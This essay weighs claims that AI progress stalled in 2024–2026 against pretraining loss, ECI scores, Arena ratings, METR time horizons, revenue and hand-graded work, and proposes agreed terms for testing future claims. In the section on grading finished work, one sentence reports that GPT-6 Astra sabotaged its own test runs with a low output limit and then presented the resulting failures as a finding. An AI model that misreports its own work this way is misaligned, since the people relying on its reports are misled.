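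Some financial claims, such as Zitron's and Marcus's in 2026, may lead readers to infer from AI companies' losses that the technology itself has stalled. OpenAI does lose money; Landymore reports an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the latest quarter, more than its revenue.

The inference works only if customers pay roughly what the models are worth to them, and competition prevents that. Suppose a model costs $10 to run on a job that saves a customer $100. A lone seller could charge almost $100. When a rival offers an equally good model, the price falls towards $10 and neither company recovers the cost of training. If both release models next year that save the customer $200, the price may stay near $10, and both companies would still be losing money even though their models had become twice as valuable.

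Losses can also have causes unrelated to the models. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Nolan attributes this mainly to expensive computing power that the company had rented at short notice. The costs also included $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Anthropic's net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because its convertible notes had become more valuable. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly attributes an earlier paper loss of $80 billion to a rise in Anthropic's share price, which reflected investors' growing confidence.

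A loss would be stronger evidence about technical progress if a company kept its old models on sale, spent far more on a new one and found that customers wouldn't pay extra for it. Slok claims that mainstream companies are roughly like these customers, neither needing the latest model nor willing to pay for it. But a firm that wants AI to sort its invoices may have had all the capability it needs since 2024, so its refusal to upgrade is poor evidence about whether frontier models are still improving.

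### From growth to no wall

Rapid revenue growth doesn't prove that models are still improving either. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% at the end of July 2026. Webull's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push* reports analysts' estimate that Luna's revenue on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, then rose by 34%. The model was the same, but usage grew enough to more than offset the price cut. Some of the users had probably switched from other models, so revenue across the market rose by less.

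Revenue can also keep growing during the lag that Narayanan and colleagues describe, as products and customers catch up with existing models. If models stopped improving today, and the share of firms using them in daily work rose from 10% to 20% and then to 40%, sales at constant prices would double twice.

Computing capacity can also limit revenue growth. LexisNexis' *OpenAI CFO says annualized revenue crosses $20 billion in 2025* gives annualized revenue of $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025. Computing capacity rose from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts, so both grew a little more than threefold. These figures fit two explanations. If customers were waiting for capacity, the growth mostly reflects how fast OpenAI could open data centres. If OpenAI built capacity because demand was rising, better models may explain more of the growth.

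Another doubt is that prices may be falling partly because investors cover the companies' losses, as Nils Lehr, a reader, objected in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article. If a company sells two dollars' worth of computing for one dollar, its sales will grow until its funding runs out.

Customers' choices between models on the same price list are more informative than any company's total revenue. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) quotes an analyst, Harrison Rolfes, who thinks Claude Opus 4.8 can cost less per successful task than cheaper competitors because it gets more answers right. If a cheap model costs $1 an attempt and succeeds 40% of the time, a better one costs $3 and succeeds 80% of the time, and having an employee check each attempt costs $5, then a successful result costs (1 + 5)/0.4, or $15, from the cheap model and (3 + 5)/0.8,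 or $10, from the better one. The better model's higher success rate makes it sensible to pay three times as much per attempt. If large numbers of customers keep moving to more expensive new models while the old ones remain available, capability that matters to them is probably still rising, although their spending won't show whether it is rising faster or more slowly than before.

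## Expert impressions, surveys and hand-graded work

Experts form opinions about a new model within days, and sometimes before its release, whereas sales figures lag by months. Four kinds of evidence are called expert opinion, and each comes from people with access to different information.

| Evidence | What the expert has seen | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders' remarks | An unreleased and often unfinished model | Whether that model met the company's hopes |
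| First reactions | A released product, for a few days | How well it did on whatever the reviewer tried |
| Surveys | Whatever each respondent happens to know | What experts believe about the exact question asked |
| Structured grading | Finished work and a marking scheme | How close the work comes to a stated standard |

### Insiders and their hopes

While OpenAI employees were voicing doubts about Orion in November 2024, an Anthropic spokesperson told TIME that the company had seen no "deviations from scaling laws". Both could be right, since the employees were judging one model's quality and the spokesperson was talking about a predicted curve. The doubts deserve more weight because they went against the employees' interests. Anthropic's chief executive had said the week before that if it couldn't produce more powerful models, "we've failed deeply as a company", so its spokesperson was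 unlikely to announce a slowdown.

Insiders also compare a model with what they had hoped for. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, got the sense from conversations at OpenAI and Anthropic that staff had expected AI to be able to write a PhD thesis by then. A model could fall well short of that and still be a large improvement over earlier models.

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, so outsiders could check the leaks. It falls between GPT-4o and o1 in the capability scores that Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published in December 2026, and Arena's voters still rank it above o3 for everyday chat. This fits one employee's impression that Orion had improved more at language than at coding, so the insiders seem to have described their model fairly well. The mistake was to treat their description of Orion as a forecast for the industry, because people couldn't learn from trying Orion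 how far reasoning models would go.

### GPT-4.5: modest gains at a high price

Sam Altman warned at the launch that GPT-4.5 wasn't a reasoning model and wouldn't "crush benchmarks". On mathematics, users coming from o1 saw a step backwards, while those coming from GPT-4o saw a modest improvement. Developers paid $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, respectively 30 and 15 times the price of GPT-4o. At those prices, many reviewers were judging whether the model was worth the money rather than whether it was better.

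Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had early access to GPT-4.5 and found everything a little better, in ways that were hard to pinpoint. He then posted five prompts on X, each with one answer from GPT-4.5 and one from an older model, without saying which was which. His followers preferred the older model's answer on four of the five. Karpathy's possible explanations included that most voters lacked the taste to notice the improvement, that the sample was too small and that he had imagined the difference. Five prompts are too few to tell which explanation is right. But hiding the models' identities kept their names and prices from influencing the votes, which was true of almost no other first reaction.

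### GPT-5: a new product as well as a new model

OpenAI encouraged high expectations for GPT-5, which came out on 7 August 2025. Sam Altman compared using it to talking to a PhD-level expert. Many users were disappointed, and Gary Marcus called the model overdue, overhyped and underwhelming.

Much of the anger was about the product. OpenAI removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT's menu the day it launched GPT-5, and some users missed GPT-4o's warmer manner. The software that chose between quick answers and longer reasoning broke for part of that day, which Altman said made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". OpenAI gave paying users GPT-4o back within days. Someone who complained that week might have been reacting to the removal of older models, the software failure or GPT-5 itself.

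Altman said that the share of free users who used reasoning on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% after the launch, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. Most people's impressions on a given day therefore came from quick answers, which gave a poor view of the model's main strength.

OpenAI had also released much of the improvement earlier, in smaller steps. METR's original estimates of 50% time horizons show this:

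| Model | Released | Time horizon | Multiple of previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9 minutes | 1.8 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 22 minutes | 2.4 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes | 1.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 92 minutes | 2.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 137 minutes | 1.5 |

GPT-5's horizon was 27 times as long as GPT-4's, but only 1.5 times as long as o3's. GPT-5 would probably have seemed like a large advance if OpenAI had released nothing between it and GPT-4. The step from o3 to GPT-5 was the smallest in the table, but it took less than four months, and a factor of 1.5 in that time is close to the old pace of one doubling every seven months. A critic could fairly say that GPT-5 fell short of the preceding year's faster pace, but not that progress had stopped.

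The disappointment with GPT-5 was poor evidence about scaling up pretraining. The losses OpenAI published in November 2026 show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so GPT-5 wasn't a test of what a much better base model could do.

### One release, two impressions

By November 2026, the gap between easy and hard uses had made first reactions even harder to interpret. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that for most purposes Claude Fable 5.2 would not be appreciably better than Opus 5.5, Anthropic's cheaper existing model, but recommended Fable for difficult, complex or long tasks. Mollick (2026), who had used the model before its launch, called it "almost" AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, where AGI means AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. The two writers largely agree, but someone could quote Mowshowitz's remark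 about everyday use as a sign of a plateau and Mollick's as a sign of a breakthrough.

Reviewers also tend to remember examples that fit their view. In AGI Friday's *Fable Falls On Its Face*, a commentator who had praised an earlier Fable model describes watching it fail a question that a rival got right, and realising how much confirmation bias had influenced that praise.

### What surveys asked

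The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people for its 2025 report on the future of AI research, and 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield artificial general intelligence. The question was about whether scaling would eventually produce general intelligence, not how fast AI was improving, though people have cited the result as evidence that scaling has stalled. A researcher who expected models to improve steadily for twenty years and then stop short of general intelligence would have answered "very unlikely". The phrase "current AI approaches" is also vague. Some respondents could have taken it to mean only larger pretraining runs, while others included reinforcement learning and long reasoning.

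In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens within the century, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions, expected it in 2047. These dates depend on the last occupation in which AI overtakes professionals, and it could overtake them in most others decades earlier. But the assumption makes the dates earlier than they would otherwise be, because it excludes the possibility that AI never reaches the milestone.

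Neither survey asked whether progress had been slower over the past year than over the year before. Asking the same panel the same question repeatedly would come closer to detecting a slowdown, since steadily later forecast dates would show experts losing confidence. But the answers would still measure belief, which a single release can change substantially.

In January, Ajeya Cotra forecast that AI agents would reach a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Claude Opus 4.6 then solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least some of the time. Within weeks, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence and guessed that agents would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

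METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is closer to the January forecast than to the revised one, though it was measured on different tasks. Since a careful forecaster quadrupled an estimate after one strong result, other people could probably lower theirs too far after one weak result.

### Feeling faster and being slower

METR ran a randomized trial from February to June 2025 that tested whether experts can judge AI's effect on their own work. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them about 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). Outside experts were no more accurate. Economists had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine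 learning researchers 38%.

On a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers took an average of 119 minutes with AI but thought they had taken 80. They therefore underestimated their time with AI by about a third.

METR (2026) describes a follow-up that began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

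METR thinks the real time saving was probably larger than measured, because developers had come to dislike working without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do unaided. (METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.) If AI cuts the time needed by 5% for 70% of a developer's work and by 60% for the rest, the average saving is 21.5%, but a developer who submits only the first kind of task will show a saving of 5%. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their hours hard to count. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models do speed developers up, and that this kind of trial has become unreliable.

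The first trial is a good reason to distrust people who cite their own productivity as proof that AI is still improving, and equally those who say they have noticed no improvement. If the returning developers had felt 20% faster in both studies, a survey would have found no progress, even though their measured time on a 100-minute task would have fallen from about 119 minutes to 82. The real change is uncertain, since the intervals are wide and the two groups weren't identical. But self-reports would track the trend only if people misjudged their speed by the same factor each time, and there is no evidence that they do.

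Developers may be able to partly rank tasks by how much AI helps, even when their estimates of the amount are badly off. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a time saving of 6% across all tasks in the follow-up, and 12% on those that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. They made these predictions before learning whether they could use AI.

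### Grading finished work

In structured grading, an expert judges the work itself, which is easier than judging how long it would otherwise have taken. Structured grading also catches faults that automatic tests miss. METR (2025) gave an AI agent 18 real issues from two code repositories used in the first trial. The agent's solutions passed the original authors' tests 38% of the time, but people who reviewed the passing solutions against a rubric found none ready to merge.

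The choice of work matters as much as the grader. For OpenAI's GDPval, a set of tasks from many occupations, experts compared model and human work without knowing which was which. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to human performance in nearly all job sectors in September 2025. In the Remote Labor Index, launched soon afterwards, people also compare AI work with a paid professional's, but on 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video. At launch, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of them. According to The Decoder, Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% eight months later. People can cite the sixfold rise as evidence against a stall, or the failure on five projects out of six as evidence for one.

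Researchers at Epoch AI tested models on their own jobs. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how one of them, Anson Ho, gave AI three tasks in February: rebuilding an interactive web page for an economic model, writing an article and moving a finished article onto two websites. The AI failed all three. The exercise is more useful than most impressions because Ho set a standard, work good enough to use in practice, and forecast when AI would meet it. Ho gave the web page task a 10% chance of success by the end of 2026 and 50% by late 2027.

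In October the organisation expanded this to 11 tasks in five areas. Each model received roughly what a new employee would, including a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt with no human help (Stewart describes the set-up). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the items on the marking scheme. The paper warns that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, because the items they met may have been the easier ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

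Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the test in November on six models. The two newest leading models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tie on the ECI but averaged 82% and 65% on this test. No model met the standard for employees on any task, so the number of tasks passed did not improve between October and November. If the marking stayed the same, however, Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points over those weeks, while OpenAI's didn't change.

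The 17-point gap is suggestive, but the test has only 11 tasks. The gap could come from just two tasks on which one model got full marks and the other got nothing. The result also applies to only one organisation's work and standards. It is still good evidence that models that tie on the index can differ enough for an employer to notice.

### Making impressions usable

Blinding is the easiest improvement, because graders who don't know which model wrote an answer can't mark it up for the model's reputation or down for its price. Models have recognisable habits, though, so the organiser may also need to put all the answers into the same format. AI graders aren't yet a good alternative. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* points out that exposing one faked 3D image required opening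 the project file and inspecting the geometry, which an AI judge won't do if it can't reliably operate the software.

Graders also need a stable set of tasks, and criteria written before they see the answers. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Dropping solved tasks makes sense for finding out what AI can't yet do, but if Epoch AI kept doing it, the average score could stay level for years while models improved.

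Graders' standards can rise, as those of Arena's voters did, even when the criteria are fixed. To correct for this, evaluators can mix unlabelled answers from older models with the new ones. Suppose a grader gave last year's best model 70 out of 100 and gives this year's best model 70 as well, which looks like a stall. If the same grader now gives last year's answers 50, the new model is 20 points better and the grader has become stricter.

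Finally, most reviewers try far too few examples to form a reliable impression. If experts prefer a new model's answers 60% of the time, a reviewer who makes ten blind comparisons has a 37% chance of seeing it win half or fewer. With a hundred comparisons, that chance falls to about 3%.

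## The same claims judged by each measure

Three wall claims have clear dates and enough data around them to judge. In November 2024, people said that scaling had hit a wall. In August 2025, many took GPT-5 as the sign of a plateau. In 2026, critics said that AI was slowing down. The table treats each one as a claim that progress had stopped or had fallen to less than half its earlier pace, and gives one of four verdicts:

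- supported, if the measure stopped improving or improved at less than half the earlier pace;
- contradicted, if it kept improving faster than that;
- mixed, if the answer changes with the company or with the model used for comparison;
- not tested, if the data can't separate better models from other causes.

For measures with no earlier pace to compare with, "contradicted" means only that progress hadn't stopped. The pretraining loss row covers the part of each claim that concerns pretraining.

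| Measure | November 2024: scaling has hit a wall | August 2025: GPT-5 shows a plateau | 2026: AI is slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Mixed. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat after GPT-4, but Anthropic's fell 5% between February and June 2024 | Mixed. OpenAI's loss was still nearly flat, but Anthropic's fell about 4% in the year to mid-2025 | Contradicted. Both companies' losses fell faster than before |
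| ECI | Contradicted. The best score rose 10 points in the year before the claim and 14 in the year after | Contradicted. The best score rose 20 points in the year to GPT-5's release and 4 in the year before that | Contradicted. The yearly gain never fell below half the previous one on the dates checked below |
| Preference ratings | Contradicted. The top rating rose by 47 points a year up to February 2025 and by 90 a year afterwards | Mixed. Arena's voters rank GPT-5 below GPT-4.5, but the top rating kept rising | Supported. From March to November the top rating rose at 36 points a year, down from 90 |
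| Time horizon | Contradicted. In September 2024, o1-preview had more than twice GPT-4o's horizon | Contradicted. GPT-5's horizon was 15 times GPT-4o's | Contradicted. Horizons doubled about every 3.6 months |
| Revenue and usage | Not tested. OpenAI's sales tripled in the next year, but new customers could explain that | Not tested. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose by nearly 80% in half a year, with the same doubt about the cause | Mixed. Anthropic's growth slowed sharply between two quarters, but its revenue was 12 times the previous year's |
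| Expert impressions | Mixed. Some of Orion's testers were disappointed, while Anthropic reported no slowdown | Mixed. Many users were disappointed, partly by changes to the product | Contradicted. The best score on the hand-graded Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in eight months |

### November 2024: a stall that had already ended

Anyone can calculate a yearly rate of change from two models in Epoch AI's September 2026 table of ECI scores, but the choice of models can determine whether scaling appears to have stalled.

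| From | To | Points gained | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (126.2), March 2023 | GPT-4o (128.8), May 2024 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 (126.2), March 2023 | GPT-4.5 (137.6), February 2025 | 11.4 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o (128.8), May 2024 | GPT-4.5 (137.6), February 2025 | 8.8 | 11.1 |
| GPT-4 (126.2), March 2023 | o1 (142.7), December 2024 | 16.5 | 9.3 |
| GPT-4o (128.8), May 2024 | o1 (142.7), December 2024 | 13.9 | 23.2 |
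| GPT-4 (126.2), March 2023 | GPT-5 (150.0), August 2025 | 23.8 | 9.9 |

OpenAI made all of these models, yet the fastest rate is more than ten times the slowest. Starting from GPT-4o instead of GPT-4 nearly doubles the rate for models without reasoning. Ending with o1 instead of GPT-4.5 doubles the rate again, to 23.2 points a year.

The slow rates are also the least certain. Epoch AI's 90% intervals run from 120.8 to 130.1 for GPT-4 and from 124.2 to 130.7 for GPT-4o, so the true gain between them could have been zero or several times the estimated 2.6 points. The interval for o1, from 140.9 to 143.7, is far above both.

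In mid-November 2024 nobody outside the labs could have made most of these comparisons, because o1 came out a month later and GPT-4.5 three months later. The best public model at the time was o1-mini, at 136.6, and the best without reasoning was the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 134.3. These scores suggest that progress had stalled but had since resumed. The best score rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released almost a year later. It then rose by 7.8 points in the eight months to October 2024, even without counting reasoning models. The doubling time for time horizons also fell, from more than 16 months at the pace from GPT-4 to GPT-4o to about three and a half months at the pace from GPT-4o to o1.

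OpenAI's customers had more reason to notice a stall than Anthropic's. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129.4, just 0.6 points above the May version, while Anthropic improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 4.3 points between June and October.

The claim also fails if reasoning models are left out. From the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4.5, the best score without reasoning rose by 3.3 points in four months, a rate of 9.5 points a year. Epoch AI's series of record-setting models without reasoning ends with GPT-4.5, so it can't show whether such models stalled later in 2025.

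In January 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) put the claim more carefully, saying that the "pretraining paradigm" might be hitting a wall and that major companies were turning to alternatives such as reasoning at the time of use. The distinction mattered in practice because governments were drafting AI laws that largely assumed pretraining at greater scale was the path to more advanced AI. Companies were plainly turning to alternatives, but whether pretraining was hitting a wall is harder to judge, as OpenAI's record shows.

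### Flat base models and rising capability

Three statements about OpenAI and the wider field between March 2023 and December 2025 sound alike but get different verdicts.

| Statement | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's shipped base models barely improved | Supported, apart from GPT-4.5 | GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same pretraining loss |
| Scaling up pretraining stopped working | Not tested | OpenAI hasn't published the compute behind each model |
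| AI progress stalled | Contradicted | OpenAI alone went from 126.2 on the ECI with GPT-4 to 153.3 with GPT-5.2 |

The first statement applies only to shipped models. Those don't show what a larger model could do, and GPT-4.5 did reach a lower loss.

Anthropic's loss also had a flat stretch between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though the later model scores 11.8 points higher on the ECI. Someone who saw both companies' losses in November 2024 would have found no recent improvement at either, even though the finished models were improving quickly at the time.

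Faisal quotes Kaplan's explanation that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. A model with a low loss should have at least a certain level of ability, but a model with a higher loss may have improved a lot through later training. A falling loss is therefore fairly good evidence that scaling has not stalled, while a flat loss is weak evidence that it has.

### August 2025: GPT-5 compared with what?

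GPT-5's gain looks very different depending on the earlier model:

| Earlier model | ECI | GPT-5's lead | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro, June 2025 | 147.5 | 2.5 | 15.7 |
| o3, April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 137.6 | 12.4 | 28.1 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 128.8 | 21.2 | 17.2 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 126.2 | 23.8 | 9.9 |

A subscriber who already used o3 had good reason to be underwhelmed by GPT-5's three-point lead. But even the lowest rate in the last column is well above the 6 points a year that the models without reasoning gained. People who mostly got GPT-5's quick answers, though, wouldn't have seen its full 21-point gain over GPT-4o.

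Critics also compared the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Epoch AI found dramatic improvements in both steps on the benchmarks people followed at the time. This is good evidence against a plateau, but it can't show which step was larger, because the benchmarks were different.

On task length, the critics' best comparison is between GPT-5 and o3. GPT-5's gain over o3 kept up with METR's long-run trend, but *METR Time Horizons* finds that 2025's models as a group doubled their task length every three and a half months, and GPT-5's gain was only a little over half that pace. METR had noted in its original report that progress might have sped up in 2024, but that estimate rested on six data points, and the larger task set that confirmed it didn't come out until January 2026. A critic in August 2025 could therefore reasonably have doubted that progress was speeding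 up, though the case for a plateau was much weaker.

Evidence from pretraining gives the critics some support at OpenAI but little elsewhere. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's loss improved by 0.012 from Claude Fable 5.2 to its unreleased November 2026 model, almost as much as in the whole year from mid-2024 to mid-2025. Anthropic's loss had therefore fallen by about 4% in the year before GPT-5 came out. Since it was still at its 2024 level in February 2025, the fall must have come in the last few months before GPT-5's release.

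### 2026: the verdict changed between September and November

Comparing the latest twelve months with the twelve before avoids having to choose particular models. It doesn't remove the effect of the date.

| Twelve months to | Best ECI at the start | Best ECI at the end | Gain | Gain in the previous twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025, GPT-5's release | 130.0 | 150.0 | 20.0 | 3.8 |
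| 8 June 2026, Zitron's article | 147.1 | 161.7 | 14.6 | 18.3 |
| 1 September 2026 | 150.0 | 162.5 | 12.5 | 20.0 |
| 15 November 2026 | 150.3 | 174 | 23.7 | 13.7 |

On 1 September, progress over the past year had been 38% slower than over the year before. That isn't less than half, but if "sharply slowed" meant falling below two-thirds of the earlier pace, the ECI would have supported the claim. Part of the reason is that the earlier year included the one-off jump to reasoning models. Ten weeks later, progress was running 73% faster than a year earlier. Moving that last date by three days, to 18 November, cuts the speed-up to about 27%, because Google had released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. (The 174 comes from a later version of the index than the other scores, which could shift it by a point or two.)

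Public scores changed little over the summer, but Anthropic's internal models kept improving. On the company's internal version of the index, Fable 5 scores 169.9, while 机器之心 reports 175.8 for an unreleased August model and 181.8 for one from September. A year-on-year comparison of public scores therefore depends on when companies chose to release their models, at both the start and the end of the year.

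Pretraining loss gives the clearest evidence against a stall in 2026, because OpenAI's loss began falling several times faster early in the year. Techkoll describes no trend break in the two capability indexes, which also means that neither index slowed down at that point.

Time horizons also provide evidence against a slowdown. Kinniment and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 3.6 months, which would have to be badly wrong for growth to have slowed. A 10% error, more than ErnestScribbler found in any reanalysis, would still leave the doubling time below four months. The evidence is weaker for reliable work inside companies, where Naam found much slower growth.

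Arena's ratings are the exception. Improvement in the top rating fell by more than half, which meets the test for a sharp slowdown. This is probably because the best models had little left to gain on everyday questions. "AI is slowing down" may have been a fair description of 2026 for someone who uses a chatbot to write emails and look up recipes.

The claims about money need a separate test. Zitron's total of $3 trillion isn't due until the end of 2030, but Zitron also writes that Anthropic must reach its projected revenue of $174 billion a year by 2029 to pay for its computing contracts. The company booked $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to $68 billion a year, so it needs to grow by a little under 40% a year. It grew by 47% in that quarter alone. Anthropic is therefore growing faster than this target requires for now, but it could reach the target and still lose money,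 and one company's sales can't show whether the industry will earn enough.

The AI100 panel's claim that scaling is reaching its limits is about data and compute, and it fits the falling losses better than it first appears to. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, says the panel expects future gains to come from better algorithms, longer reasoning and models smaller than today's. Kaplan's view that algorithms now drive most capability growth fits that forecast, so AI progress can speed up even in a year when scaling data and compute contributes less. The cause of Anthropic's acceleration is still uncertain. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for its view that AI had probably driven much of the gain.

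The panel also warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it, and OpenAI published its losses twelve days later.

### The no-wall claims

People who deny there is a wall can also be right about one thing and have no evidence for another. The same four verdicts apply, but "supported" now means that the evidence favours the no-wall statement.

| Statement | On capability | On pretraining |
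|---|---|---|
| Altman, November 2024: "there is no wall" | Supported. The best ECI score rose 13.7 points in the next twelve months | Not tested. OpenAI's losses stayed nearly flat, but nobody outside knows whether it trained larger models |
| Anthropic spokesperson, November 2024: no deviations from scaling laws | Not tested. The scaling laws forecast loss, not the ability of a finished model | Not tested. Anthropic has published its losses, but not the compute for each one |
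| OpenAI, August 2025: GPT-5 is "a significant leap in intelligence" | Mixed. GPT-5 is 21.2 points above GPT-4o but only 2.5 above o3-pro | Not tested. GPT-5 had no much stronger base model |
| Stanford HAI, April 2026: capability is accelerating | Mixed. Capability was rising fast, but by less than in the year before | Supported, but only by losses that OpenAI published in November |

Altman's statement that "there is no wall" was right about whether models would keep getting better, which was the question most listeners cared about. The best public evidence on bigger base models is GPT-4.5, which came out two months after o1 and scored five points lower. The results don't show that his statement holds for pretraining.

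OpenAI said that GPT-5 was a leap over *all* its previous models, which include o3-pro. GPT-5 led o3-pro by 2.5 points and came out two months later. Epoch AI finds that reasoning models improve by 14 points a year, so 2.5 points is about two months of progress. GPT-5 was almost exactly on trend, so both "plateau" and "leap" misdescribe it.

The word "accelerating" in Stanford's AI Index has a similar problem, because it is correct with a 2023 baseline but wrong with a 2025 one, and the report gives neither. Progress was clearly faster than before reasoning models, but on any day in April 2026, the best ECI score had risen less over the past twelve months than over the twelve months before.

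### Verdicts that survive a change of measure

The claim that finished models had stopped improving was wrong in all three cases. Within a year of each claim, or by the latest reading in 2026, models had set new records on the ECI, on Arena and in task length. This conclusion depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them would not change it.

The rows of the table are not independent evidence. The ECI and METR's time horizon both rely heavily on programming tasks, and both began rising faster when developers started training models to reason. WeirdML V2 is a better cross-check for November 2024. Epoch AI found that progress on it continued at a constant rate, which contradicts the claim that progress had stalled, as the ECI does, but does not support the claim that progress has sped up.

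Whether progress slowed sharply in 2026 depends on the measure. Arena's ratings show a sharp slowdown in everyday chat, while pretraining loss and task length do not show one, and the ECI results were less favourable in September than in November. A verdict on the whole year therefore needs to specify the kind of work and the closing date.

Claims about pretraining depend most on which company's models someone looks at. It is still unclear, for both OpenAI and Anthropic, whether each increase in compute lowers the loss as much as it used to, and better benchmark scores or higher sales can't show whether it does.

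## Agreeing on measures and thresholds in advance

The ECI supported different conclusions about 2026 in September and November, so each side could have picked the month that suited it. Two people who had agreed in August on a baseline, a threshold and a closing date would have got a single answer.

### Terms for the next claim

The main measure should match whatever has supposedly stalled. The two sides should also name a second measure that could plausibly disagree with it.

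| What supposedly stalled | Main measure | Second measure |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Loss plotted against training compute | Test scores when models answer without written reasoning |
| Finished models | ECI | Hand-graded freelance projects |
| Agents on long tasks | 50% time horizon | Success rates on a company's own assignments |
| Everyday chat | Arena rating relative to one old model | Blind grading of old and new answers by the same people |
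| Value to customers | Booked revenue under one accounting method | Share of customers moving to more expensive new models |

The second measure must be able to show a change in the pace of progress. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review considers the central question to be how far gains on automatically checkable tasks carry over to work whose success is harder to measure. METR's task in which models design new AI evaluations addresses that question, but every model has failed it so far, so it can't show a slowdown.

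Suppose someone predicts that AI progress will slow sharply in 2027. Before the year begins, the two sides could write down these terms:

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The leading models improve half as fast in 2027 as before |
| Main measure | Slope of a line through the ECI scores of the main OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models released in 2027 |
| Second measure | Remote Labor Index; if it disagrees, the verdict covers benchmark tasks only |
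| Baseline | 14 points a year |
| Slowdown that counts | A fall to 7 points a year |
| Closing date | 31 December 2027 |
| Data version | All scores, old and new, from Epoch AI's table on 31 January 2028 |
| Who decides | One named person who has already accepted the job |
| Supported | The 90% interval for the new rate is entirely below 10.5 |
| Contradicted | The interval is entirely above 10.5 |
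| Undecided | The interval includes 10.5, or Epoch AI has stopped publishing the index |

The cut-off of 10.5 is halfway between the old rate of 14 and the predicted rate of 7. If the cut-off were 7 and the true rate had slowed to 7, random error would put the measured rate above the cut-off about half the time.

The baseline of 14 points a year comes from record-setting models. Epoch AI reached broadly the same conclusions about acceleration when it used only the main numbered releases from the three companies, but the two sides should still refit the baseline to the models they plan to count.

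Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, so "half as fast" has no fixed meaning for capability itself. Specifying ECI points in the terms doesn't solve that problem, but it makes clear that the verdict is about the index.

The data version matters because published figures change. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February 2026 and corrected a calculation error on 3 March, so a bet that closed at the end of February would have used a figure that METR replaced within days. The choice of tasks matters too. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14 and a half hours to something like 8 or 20 hours.

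### How long a halved rate takes to show

The simplest test compares two models released some time apart and asks whether the newer one falls short of the old trend by more than the noise. If σ is the standard error of one model's score and the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between two scores is √2 × σ. The shortfall reaches twice that noise after

waiting time = 2 × √2 × σ / (old rate − new rate)

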